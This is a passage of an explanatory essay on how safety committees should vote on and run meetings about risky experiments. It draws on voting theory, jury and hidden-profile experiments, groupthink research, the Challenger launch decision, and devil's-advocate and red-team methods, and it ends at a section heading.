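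The Sanhedrin, an ancient court, tried capital cases under Talmudic law with 23 or 71 judges, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* explains the rule as a defence against rulers and powerful litigants who could bribe or threaten the judges. Judges under such pressure all convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty, so a lone dissent is a sign that the court was free. In this model, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than a vote with one dissenter if the chance that the court was bribed or threatened is above a certain threshold. The threshold is lower for larger courts, because their judges are less likely to agree unanimously when free of pressure. For a committee of seven whose members are right 70% of the time, the threshold is only about 0.1%. If the loss is 100 times the gain, the committee should stop acting on unanimous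 approval once the chance of a shared blind spot exceeds about 1.9%.

The comparison is imperfect because Dewan assumes that the captured judges' verdict is unrelated to the truth. When scientists copy the first speaker, that speaker probably had some evidence, in which case their agreement is worth something. Scientists who all rely on the same faulty measurement are closer to Dewan's case.

A committee would also have trouble adopting the Sanhedrin's rule, because members who favoured an experiment would soon learn to have one of them vote no. Dewan argues that free judges who want a conviction can do this harmlessly, and that the rule still deters a corrupt ruler as long as a convincing dissent is hard to arrange. In a research group, anyone could easily arrange a token no vote, including members with an honest blind spot. It would be more useful to treat a unanimous yes as a reason to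 find out how many members checked the critical steps themselves. If all seven relied on one person's calculation, the committee has only one independent judgement.

### Voters who discount their own doubts

Under a unanimity rule, a member's vote changes the outcome only if the other six all vote yes. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a rational voter takes this into account, and that unanimity can therefore lead people to vote against their own evidence.

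If a member's own study suggests that the experiment is unsafe, her vote makes a difference only when the other six all vote yes. If they are voting honestly, six members have then judged the experiment safe and only she has judged it unsafe. The chance that it is unsafe is about 0.08%, well below the threshold, so she should vote yes despite her doubts.

But if every doubtful member reasons this way, all seven always vote yes and nobody can learn anything from the others' votes. A doubtful member then has only her own doubts to go on, so she should put the chance that the experiment is unsafe at about 11% and vote no. The only stable behaviour that treats all members alike is for those who judge the experiment safe to vote yes, and for each doubtful member to vote yes with some probability s between 0 and 1.

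A member then approves a safe experiment with probability a = 0.7 + 0.3s and an unsafe one with probability b = 0.3 + 0.7s. A doubtful member is willing to vote either way only when the odds of safety, given her own doubts and six yes votes from the others, exactly equal L/B:

19 × (0.3/0.7) × (a/b)^6 = 100.

The solution is s = 0.32, so doubtful members vote yes about a third of the time. For n members who are each right with probability q, and a starting probability p that the experiment is unsafe, the general formula is

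s = [q − c(1 − q)] / [cq − (1 − q)],

where c = [(L/B) × p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)]^(1/(n − 1)). It applies when the result is between 0 and 1.

This behaviour raises the share of unsafe experiments that pass under unanimity from 0.02% to 1.1%, and the share of safe ones from 8% to 20%. On balance the committee gains, and the value of the rule rises from +0.08 to +0.14. The members all want the same thing, and by discounting their doubts they partly correct a rule that is too strict for them. They would do much better with the five-vote rule, which is worth +0.47.

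The argument is stronger for large groups. Suppose 25 people of the same ability vote on the experiment. Because unanimity is harder to reach in a larger group, doubtful members vote yes more often, about 77% of the time. An unsafe experiment then passes 1.2% of the time and a safe one 17%. If the group required only 14 approvals, members would have reason to vote honestly, and unsafe experiments would pass 0.6% of the time and safe ones 96%. Unanimity therefore leads to more errors of both kinds. Adding more people would not reduce the rate at which it passes unsafe experiments to zero.

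When the voting rule suits the stakes, members have no reason to discount their doubts. Under the five-vote rule, a doubtful member's vote changes the outcome only when exactly four others approve. The evidence is then four favourable judgements against three doubtful ones, including hers, so the risk is 2.2% and she should vote no. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, credit David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks with the general result that a committee uses all its members' information only under a rule that gives them reason to vote honestly.

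For some experiments that rule is unanimity. If the possible loss, L, is between about 1,300 and 7,200 times the gain, B, a single doubt among the seven justifies refusing, so a doubtful member should vote no even if she knows the other six will vote yes. The objection to unanimity is therefore weakest when the possible loss is very large compared with the gain.

### Straw polls and hung juries

Real juries talk before they vote, and they can fail to agree. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added each of these possibilities to the model. With either one, Coughlan found fairly general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity avoids wrong verdicts better than any other rule.

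Talking can help, for example through a straw poll in which all seven members truthfully report their judgements before the final ballot. If at least five say "safe", all seven will agree that the experiment is worth running, and any who had doubts can vote yes. If four or fewer say "safe", all seven will vote no. The result is the same as under the five-vote rule, however many approvals the committee's rules require.

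A straw poll before the final vote works only if the members agree on how much evidence is enough. Suppose six of seven members would approve the experiment after five favourable judgements, but the seventh is more worried about a catastrophe and wants six. If the final vote must be unanimous, the six have a reason to hide their doubts in the straw poll so that the cautious member will approve. If the final vote is by majority, the cautious member has a reason to invent doubts. The committee can reduce this temptation by agreeing on B and L before anyone reports a judgement.

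Allowing for a hung jury changes how a juror should reason about her final vote. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's basic model, a single no vote acquits. In many real trials, the jurors must agree to acquit too, and a split vote leads to a mistrial. Puca, Saral and Sepe (2023), in *The Value of Consensus*, call the first rule "veto unanimity" and the second "consensus unanimity". When both verdicts require agreement, a juror's vote can matter because everyone else wants to convict or because everyone else wants to acquit, so she can no longer assume that the others all want to convict. Voting no also does less damage if she is wrong, since the case can go to a new jury. A research committee could do the same by sending a proposal back for revision or further tests when its members disagree, provided the experiment can't start in the meantime.

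### Voting when the probabilities are unknown

The figures of 5% and 70% can be quite inaccurate without changing the best rule. When L is 100, requiring five votes is still best for any starting probability from about 2.3% to 11%. Below that range a majority is enough, and above it, up to about 41%, the committee needs six votes.

Misjudging the members' ability matters in a similar way. If the starting probability is 5%, the five-vote rule is best for members who are right 64% to 84% of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, the committee needs six approvals. If they are right only 55% of the time, even a unanimous yes leaves a risk of 1.3%, above the threshold. Few committees could show that their members are right more than 55% of the time about a kind of accident that has never happened.

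A committee may be able to say only that the starting probability is between 2% and 20%. Requiring six votes instead of five then loses 0.26 in value if the true figure is 2% and gains 0.25 if it is 20%. The two rules are almost equally good for a committee that considers both ends of the range equally likely, but one that especially fears a catastrophe should require six votes.

Uncertainty can also change how people vote. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, many people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of coloured balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour they have to bet on. Andrew Ellis, in *Condorcet Meets Ellsberg* (2016), studied voters who have this aversion and judge each choice by the least favourable probability in a range. They may hedge by voting partly at random instead of following their own evidence. Ellis found that, under certain conditions,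 the jury theorem then fails completely, and in at least one of the two possible situations the chance of a correct decision stays at or below one half however large the electorate. This gives the committee of seven another reason to agree on a working range and a threshold before the vote, so that members can report which way their evidence points.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) looks for voting rules under which at least one member gets their preferred outcome more than half the time, whatever the true probabilities of how members will vote. If nothing is known about those probabilities, only majority rules, weighted or unweighted, meet this condition. Unanimity does not meet it. For example, if exactly one member of a group of seven objects each time, and is equally likely to be any of the seven, the objector always blocks the proposal and each member gets their preferred outcome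 only one time in seven.

This test suits a group choosing between options that its members simply like or dislike. It suits a safety decision much less, because the members care more about avoiding a disaster than about winning votes. A rule that usually frustrates six members may be right if it lets the seventh prevent a loss a thousand times larger than the gain.

### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested these predictions with games in which a group votes on whether a hidden box or jar contains mostly red or mostly blue balls. Each player privately draws a ball before the vote. In the jury version, one colour stands for guilt and the other for innocence, and convicting corresponds to a research group deciding to run its experiment.

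Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, ran the game with groups of three and six. Each player drew a ball that matched the truth 70% of the time. Under unanimity, with no discussion, 36% of players who drew an "innocent" ball voted to convict in groups of three, and 48% in groups of six. The formula predicts 31% and 65%. Many people discount their own evidence when they need everyone's agreement, and they do it more in larger groups.

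Groups of six convicted an innocent defendant 3% of the time under unanimity and 30% under majority rule, whereas Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory had implied that unanimity would convict more innocent defendants. Part of the explanation is that unanimity requires all six votes to convict, so a modest change in how individuals vote can greatly change the verdicts. If everyone with a "guilty" ball and 65% of players with an "innocent" ball vote to convict, the group convicts an innocent defendant 19% of the time. If the 65% falls to 48%, the group does so about 7% of the time. Any players who drew a "guilty" ball and voted to acquit would lower the rate further. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both the individual votes and the verdicts with a model in which voters reason strategically but make random mistakes, and make a mistake less often when it would lose them more.

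The choice of voting rule matters less when people can talk before voting. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv let players exchange messages before they voted. As Breitmoser and Valasek describe the results, this largely removed the gap between majority and unanimity, and most players told the truth even when their assigned interests conflicted, although theory predicts more lying. People with strong reasons to mislead their colleagues about a real proposal might be less honest, but the result supports Coughlan's view that discussion can offset much of the harm a voting rule does.

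#### Rewards for how a person votes

Committee members may care about their own vote as well as the outcome. For example, an expert who advises the US Food and Drug Administration may fear blame for approving a drug that turns out to be harmful. Breitmoser and Valasek tested how this concern affects decisions by having groups of three guess a colour. They paid everyone for a correct group decision and gave each player a bonus for voting red, whether or not red was correct. In a decision about whether to run an experiment, voting red corresponds to voting against it, and the bonus corresponds to being safe from blame for approving it.

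Under majority rule, players could vote red for the bonus and hope the other two would vote blue. Some also lied about their draw to get the others to vote blue. When the bonus was large, 21% of those who had drawn a red ball reported blue, compared with 6% under unanimity. The researchers classified 20% to 26% of players under majority rule as free-riders, who tended to report blue whatever they had drawn and then vote red. They found essentially none under unanimity. When blue was the better choice for the group, groups chose it about 60% of the time under majority rule and 83% under unanimity. The two rules did about equally well when red was better.

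Requiring everyone's approval helped because nobody could leave the unpopular vote to someone else. It reduced the equivalent of false no-gos, the error people usually expect unanimity to increase. The procedure probably helped too, since groups that needed unanimity had up to three chances to agree.

The effect should reverse if members benefit from voting yes, perhaps because they want to keep the goodwill of the colleague who proposed the experiment. Under unanimity, one no vote stops the experiment, so each doubtful member can vote yes and hope that somebody else votes no. A committee therefore needs to know which vote puts the member who casts it at a disadvantage before it can tell whether unanimity will discourage or encourage free-riding. A secret ballot reduces that disadvantage for either vote by hiding who cast it.

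#### The cost of talking

Puca and colleagues paid groups of five 100 points for a correct decision and charged each player 0, 20 or 60 points per minute of discussion. The table gives the results for free and for expensive discussion in rounds where all players had equally good information. A group made the best decision if it chose the colour that its members' combined evidence favoured.

| Rule | Groups that talked, free | Best decision, free | Groups that talked, 60 points | Best decision, 60 points |
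|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 96% | 53% | 87% |
| Veto unanimity | 90% | 86% | 7% | 71% |
| Consensus unanimity | 100% | 94% | 100% | 82% |

Consensus groups failed to decide in 16% of the rounds with expensive discussion, and these undecided rounds count against them in the table. When they did decide, they made the best decision 97% of the time. Veto groups did worst in most versions of the experiment, and the gap was largest when one player had better information than the rest. When discussion was also expensive, 46% of veto groups guessed the wrong colour, compared with 16% of majority groups and 15% of consensus groups.

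Puca and colleagues tied the rules for discussion to the rules for voting, so their experiment does not show that a veto by itself makes people talk less. In veto groups, all five players had to agree to start talking, and any one of them could end the discussion. In consensus groups, any one player could start the discussion, and all five had to agree to end it. A research committee can separate the two sets of rules, for instance by giving each member both a veto and the right to have an objection discussed. The results suggest that the right to discussion is at least as important as the veto. They provide little evidence about protection against disaster, because a wrong guess in either direction carried the same penalty.

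#### The vote that tips the decision

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, voters approve because of what they infer from the other votes. People may also give way because they don't want to be the one who blocks a decision. Diag Davenport and Yuji Winet, in *Pivotal Voting* (2022), examined jury records from Louisiana, which used to allow ten of twelve jurors to convict. They found a sharp jump in the votes at the threshold for conviction, as if jurors were reluctant to leave the group just short of a verdict.

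In experiments on group punishment, participants whose votes could tip the group into punishing someone were more likely to vote for punishment than participants whose votes could not, even when both had the same information about what the others thought. Other participants held people who blocked a punishment more responsible for the outcome than people who went along with it. Unlike the ordinary wish to conform in a discussion, this pressure depends on how many more votes are needed.

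Under a six-of-seven rule, the member whose approval would be the sixth faces the most pressure to give it. Members can avoid this by voting at the same time, so that nobody knows whose vote will settle the matter. It should also help to state in advance that an experiment without six approvals is refused. A member who withholds the sixth approval then has less reason to feel responsible for a failed meeting, because refusal is also a decision.

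### From coloured balls to real hazards

The laboratory games give better evidence about how people respond to a rule than about how often a real committee would err. The players knew the chance that each box was the right one and the chance that a ball would mislead them. They played many rounds, and Breitmoser and Valasek told them the right answer after each of 50 rounds. A committee that judges rare disasters may never find out whether its refusals were correct, and it learns that an approval was wrong only after the harm is done.

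The stakes were also small in these two more recent experiments. Players took home about 20 euros, and a mistaken "go" cost them no more than a mistaken "no-go". Someone who votes against his own evidence for a few cents might not do so if he believed that an error could start a pandemic. On the other hand, a scientist whose career depends on an experiment has far stronger reasons to misrepresent the evidence than any player had. A biosafety committee therefore cannot infer how many of its members will vote against their own evidence from the finding that 48% of players voted against their own ball, but the finding is a good reason to ask for members' judgements before the binding vote.

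Each player drew a separate ball, so a whole group could be misled by chance but not by a shared faulty measurement. The 3% rate of wrongful convictions under unanimity depends on this independence. In the example with a blind spot, unanimity lets through 10% of unsafe experiments even when everyone votes honestly.

Real committees also have an advantage over the players, who can only report the colour of a ball, because a scientist who has found a missing reaction or a leaking filter can show it to the others. Her objection may deserve much more weight than one vote in seven. Suppose one member is a specialist who is right 99% of the time and the other six are right 70% of the time. If the specialist votes no and the others vote yes, the chance that the experiment is unsafe is 3.1%, more than three times the threshold. A six-of-seven rule would let the experiment run unless the specialist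 had a veto or persuaded at least one colleague before the vote.

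## Running the meeting so that members say what they know

A specialist who finds a fault in a proposed experiment helps the committee only if she mentions it and the others listen. People often keep quiet in meetings because the chair has already taken a side, everyone else seems satisfied, or they assume someone better informed would have spoken. The best-known theory of such failures is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971.

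### Groupthink and its tests

Janis studied American policy decisions that ended badly, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two that he thought the government had handled well, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining the decision.

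The theory has three parts. The first is a set of conditions that make groupthink likely: a close-knit group, isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes one option, no methodical procedure, members with similar views, high stress and low self-esteem. The second is eight symptoms. Members believe that the group cannot fail and that it is morally right. They explain away warnings, stereotype opponents, keep their doubts to themselves, assume that everyone agrees and put pressure on dissenters. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. The third is the predicted result, a poor decision process. The group considers few options, seeks little information and ignores the risks of the option it prefers. It also makes no contingency plans, as an article in The Psychologist notes.

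The theory became famous much faster than researchers tested it. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, none of which confirmed the whole chain from conditions to bad decisions. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the historical cases and 11 laboratory studies. The table shows the results for the main conditions.

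| Condition | Historical cases | Laboratory groups |
|---|---|---|
| Close-knit group | weak link | no effect, or weak and mixed results |
| Leader promotes one option | strong link, combined with the next two | four studies in favour, one mixed |
| No methodical procedure | strong link, combined | three studies in favour, one found no effect |
| Isolation from outsiders | strong link, combined | one study, mixed |
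| Stress | weak link | few studies, mixed |

Of the conditions Janis proposed, close ties have the least support, though he considered them the most important. In one experiment, members of close-knit groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. The findings on leaders are much more consistent. Carrie Leana found that groups tended to accept a solution that their leader announced early, even though members privately agreed with it less. In an experiment by Matie Flowers, groups with a directive leader brought up fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions.

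Whether these faults lead to worse decisions is less clear. Turner and Pratkanis found little laboratory evidence that they do. Esser gives more weight to a reanalysis of one of his own experiments, in which close-knit groups without a good procedure made the worst decisions. The historical cases cannot settle the question, because researchers mostly chose decisions they already knew had ended in disaster and then looked for symptoms.

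In a 2005 review, the psychologist Robert Baron argued that Janis had described real behaviour but was wrong about where it occurs, because self-censorship, conformity and one-sided discussion are common even in groups that have no close ties and face no crisis. A committee of near-strangers is therefore also at risk. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, reports that researchers have adequately tested only a few of groupthink theory's 24 variables. The best-supported advice is for leaders to hold back their own views and for groups to follow a set procedure.

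### The *Challenger* teleconference

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* on the morning of 28 January 1986. Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of its booster rockets. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C), and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). The people who argued about the cold the night before the launch later testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

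On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, met in Utah and agreed that the cold was a serious concern. At 5:45 p.m. Eastern time they discussed it by telephone with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters. One manager, Judson Lovingood, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, but another, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions. Lovingood suggested informing the next level of management, but Reinartz decided not to.

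A second call began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people at three sites. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold O-rings would be harder and slower to seal. On an earlier flight, launched at 53°F, hot gas had escaped past an O-ring and left grease "jet black" around almost a third of a joint. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he didn't have the data. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight launched at 75°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F.

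Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but he would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, made their case again, using photographs and a sketch. Boisjoly recalled that none of the other engineers spoke for or against the launch. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers.

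At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. The launch director and the two most senior shuttle officials did not hear about the dispute before the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

#### Who had to prove what

Contractors normally had to show before a launch that their equipment was ready, but that night the engineers were trying to prove that it would fail. Lund testified that he had not noticed the change at the time and that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

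The threshold formula, B / (B + L), shows how extreme this standard was. Cancelling a launch only when a manager is 95% sure it will fail makes sense only if losing the shuttle and its crew is one-nineteenth as bad as a delay.

The engineers could have made a stronger case with data they already had. The Presidential Commission drew one graph of the flights with O-ring damage and another of all the flights. Temperature seems to matter little in the first graph, because damage occurred on both cold and warm days. The second adds the undamaged flights and shows that all four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300. This comparison would have answered the objection about the flight at 75°F, although it would not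 have proved that the joint would fail at 26°F.

A separate warning that morning failed because it was vague. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad could damage the orbiter. One of its vice presidents told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. A NASA engineering director did not take this as a "no-go", and the Commission also found Rockwell's position ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident. A chair can avoid this kind of ambiguity by asking each person directly whether they would run the experiment.

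#### Groupthink or a risk that had come to seem normal

Several researchers have called the *Challenger* decision groupthink. According to *Astronomy*, they pointed to NASA's overconfidence and to the engineers' position as outsiders from another company. Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements in the Commission's report and found that twice as many fitted the theory as contradicted it. But the Commission wrote its report to explain a failure, so the source was favourable to the theory. The teleconference also fits the theory badly in some ways, because the participants belonged to different organisations and two of them objected forcefully.

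The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules when they launched the space shuttle Challenger, but she changed her mind after reading the original records, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, traces the launch decision back to 1977. Each time engineers found unexpected damage to the boosters, they analysed it, identified a local cause and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Accepting each case made the next seem less alarming. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

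In her account, people followed the rules on the night of the call too, and this made things worse. NASA expected numbers, so Boisjoly's observations had little influence. Some people with relevant information kept quiet because they had not worked on the boosters recently. Staff at the other two sites expected NASA to call off the launch, but the Thiokol engineers did not know this. All but one of those engineers expected more damage but not a catastrophe when the call ended.

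Vaughan's account better explains why so many people began the call believing that the joint was safe enough. The Presidential Commission agreed that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat a faulty design as an acceptable risk. But a long history cannot explain why Thiokol reversed its recommendation within half an hour. The Commission's explanation for the reversal, that the managers gave way to an important customer, is more convincing. Vaughan, too, says that NASA's unusually harsh questions intimidated them.

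A better meeting might have prevented the reversal, but it would not have corrected years of growing confidence. To correct that confidence, a committee needs a list of every earlier warning it decided to accept. It should also remember that a run of successes proves little. By the rule of thumb for trials without a failure, 24 shuttle flights without a disaster were compatible with a failure rate of about 12%.

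### Facts that only one member knows

A group can make a bad decision even when nobody feels any pressure. Suppose all seven members of the committee know the same four reassuring facts, and each also knows one worrying fact that the others do not. The odds that the experiment is safe start at 19 to 1. Each reassuring fact doubles them, each worrying fact halves them, and the facts are independent.

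| Facts considered | Odds of safety | Chance that the experiment is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One member's: 4 reassuring, 1 worrying | 152 to 1 | 0.65% |
| The same, plus one colleague's warning | 76 to 1 | 1.3% |
| Everyone's: 4 reassuring, 7 worrying | 2.4 to 1 | 30% |

The committee's threshold is about 0.99%, so each member sensibly votes yes and the experiment passes, even though there is a 30% chance that it is unsafe. No voting rule can prevent this, but if one member mentions her warning, the other six should change their votes.

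Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus first tested it in 1985 by asking groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. One candidate was the best when judged on all the facts. He was chosen by 83% of groups when every member read all the facts, but by about 18% when the experimenters divided up the facts in his favour so that each member saw only some of them.

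Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one person knew, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups that mentioned more of the unshared facts made better decisions. Meeting in person rather than by computer made no clear difference, which is some reason to doubt that a video link would have saved *Challenger*.

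Facts that many members know come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact known to all seven members has a 92% chance of coming up, while a fact known to one has a 30% chance. People also judge new facts by whether they support the option they already prefer. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, therefore distinguish how intensively a group exchanges and considers information from how biased it is in doing so. A longer meeting may not help if members spend the extra time repeating what everyone knows.

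### How discussion makes groups more extreme

Discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members already favoured. In 1961 James Stoner asked people how likely success would have to be before they would advise someone to take a gamble, such as leaving a secure job for a less certain one. After discussion, groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted on average beforehand. Researchers called this the "risky shift", but adopted the broader term "group polarization" after finding that groups that start out cautious often become more cautious. In mock trials by David Myers and Martin Kaplan, jurors became more lenient after discussing weak evidence and harsher after discussing strong evidence.

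EBSCO's *Group Polarization* gives two explanations for polarization. One is that members hear new arguments, mostly for the side the majority already favours. The other is that they compare themselves with the rest of the group and shift their views to fit in.

Becoming more extreme is sometimes justified. If five members each have a separate reason to think the experiment safe, each should become more confident after hearing the other four. It is a mistake if the five reasons all come from the same measurement, or if members have changed their minds only to fit in. Discussion is likely to lead a committee of the experiment's supporters to a false go, and a committee of safety officers to a false no-go.

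### From private notes to a second meeting

#### Written private judgements

When members write down private estimates before the discussion, as in the IDEA procedure, the chair can also ask them to write down their reasons and anything they know that the others may not. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, people judged the lengths of lines while hearing others give wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own answer were much less likely to conform, even when they expected to throw the paper away.

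Writing down a verdict can also make people defend it after they hear better evidence. So the most useful part of the note is the list of facts, which the chair can read out without saying who wrote them. In the hidden-profile example, the committee would hear all seven warnings within minutes.

#### Junior members first

The chair should speak last, and junior members should speak before senior ones. Collins points out in *Group decision making* that a colleague with a reputation for good judgement can mislead the whole group if she speaks early and is wrong. Lund, of Thiokol, said that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, but his colleague Mason said that the NASA managers' comments had made little difference to him.

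Having members give their opinions in order from most junior to most senior is an old practice, which the judges of the Sanhedrin followed in capital cases. There is little direct evidence for this order, and the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in a theoretical model that having the least able expert speak first is not always best. The experiments on directive leaders give much better support for having the chair give an opinion last.

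#### Reasons before positions

Members should discuss the evidence before anyone says how they intend to vote. In experiments that Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt published in 2010, people who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. In studies of mock juries, those that began with the evidence also discussed it more thoroughly than those that began with a ballot. However, the juries chose their own approach, so other differences between them may explain the result.

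A straw poll lets committee members combine their judgements, but an early one shows everyone which side is winning before they have heard the facts. The chair can collect private estimates at the start and reveal them only after the committee has gone through the evidence. The chair should also say at the start that the experiment will not run unless the evidence meets the agreed threshold, so that doubtful members do not have to prove that it will fail.

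#### Simultaneous ballots

Suppose the seven members vote aloud in turn under the five-vote rule. Each follows her own judgement until one side is two votes ahead, and everyone after that copies the leading side.

| Method | Unsafe experiment runs | Safe experiment runs | Value, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vote at once | 2.9% | 65% | +0.47 |
| Vote in turn and copy a two-vote lead | 14.4% | 78% | +0.02 |

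Copying earlier votes makes an unsafe experiment five times as likely to run and removes almost all the value of having a committee. If the first two members wrongly vote yes, the others follow, and the unanimous approval reflects only two independent judgements.

The US Food and Drug Administration had a similar worry about its advisory committees, the outside experts who advise it on new drugs. Members used to vote one after another, and the agency feared that early votes would influence later ones. In 2007 and 2008 it moved to simultaneous voting, after which each member publicly states and explains his or her vote. The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord analysed the committees' votes and estimated that, under the old system, some members had followed earlier voters against their own judgement. Whether the committees now give better advice is harder to tell, because there is seldom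 an agreed right answer to compare it with. Simultaneous voting also doesn't stop members from influencing one another during the discussion beforehand.

These ballots are simultaneous but not secret. Secrecy protects a junior scientist who votes against her supervisor's experiment, but it also lets members vote carelessly without having to justify themselves. Evidence from other groups shows both effects. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that they then voiced less disagreement with the chairman. But Esser describes an experiment in which groups that had to answer for their decisions found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A committee whose members depend on one another for jobs or grants has more reason to keep individual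 votes secret. It can still publish the result and the arguments on each side.

#### A second meeting

Janis advised groups to appoint a devil's advocate, and to meet again after reaching a provisional decision so that members could raise any remaining doubts. Norman Maier and Richard Hoffman found in 1960 that groups often produced a better solution when asked to solve the same problem again. The problem they used was a workplace dispute, and nobody has shown the same benefit for decisions about rare disasters.

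The value of a second meeting depends on whether members judge the evidence afresh. Suppose the experiment needs five votes at each meeting, and the second judgements are independent of the first. When the possible loss is 1,000 times the gain, holding two meetings is worth +0.36, compared with −0.83 for a single five-vote ballot and +0.12 for a single six-vote ballot. When the loss is only 100 times the gain, two meetings are worth +0.39, slightly less than the +0.47 from one ballot, because they block more safe experiments. If everyone repeats their first vote, the second meeting adds nothing. The chair should therefore give members something to do between meetings, such as checking a calculation or plotting all the data instead of only the failures.

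The committee should not let the experiment start before the second meeting. Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation the night before the Challenger launch. Lund testified that it took him several days to realise that they had begun demanding proof that the launch would fail instead of proof that it was safe.

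## Assigning someone to argue against the experiment

Nobody at Thiokol had the job of challenging the managers' reasoning. A committee can give someone that job before it meets. It can also protect people who volunteer objections.

### Five methods

A devil's advocate criticises a proposal without having to offer an alternative. The name comes from the church lawyer who argued against candidates for sainthood. Most experiments on groups use a version in which half of the group writes down a recommendation with the facts and assumptions behind it. The other half criticises it, the first half revises it, and they repeat this until both halves can accept the result.

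In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also write a rival plan. They reverse the proposal's main assumptions and build the best plan they can on the reversed ones. The two teams then debate until they agree which assumptions to keep, and write a joint plan based on those. Cosier saw the rival plan as the fundamental difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, and suspected that groups could get the same benefits without a rival plan. For a dangerous experiment, though, the rival plan is useful in itself, because it might include a pilot or a safer organism that the committee would otherwise never have discussed.

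A red team tries to make the plan fail. It agrees with the committee on what it may attack, looks for weaknesses as an opponent would, and reports what it managed to do, so the committee has test results to consider as well as arguments. Before a virus experiment, for example, it could try to get a harmless dummy sample out of the building past the usual checks.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in 2007. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has gone ahead and failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have covered every reason, then change the plan to deal with the most serious ones.

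The fifth method is a protected channel for real dissent, where people raise their own objections instead of arguing an assigned side. Anyone who disagrees with a decision has a set way to take the objection to more senior people, and nobody is allowed to punish them for it.

### Do assigned critics improve decisions?

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published the best-known comparison of devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus. Small groups of business students worked on a company's strategy using one of the three methods; the consensus groups talked until everyone could accept a plan. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together, which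 matters to a committee that meets every month.

Most later studies found that some criticism is better than none. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either conflict method did significantly better than the average of their own members. Findings differ more on which method is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer to write their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game, and dialectical inquiry led to the best long-term position and the most satisfied players.

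Charles Schwenk combined the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that individuals who had heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who had not. These people were judging alone, so the result is weaker evidence about a committee whose members also have to get along with the critic. None of the business tasks in these experiments involved a small chance of a disaster.

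### Assigned and sincere dissent

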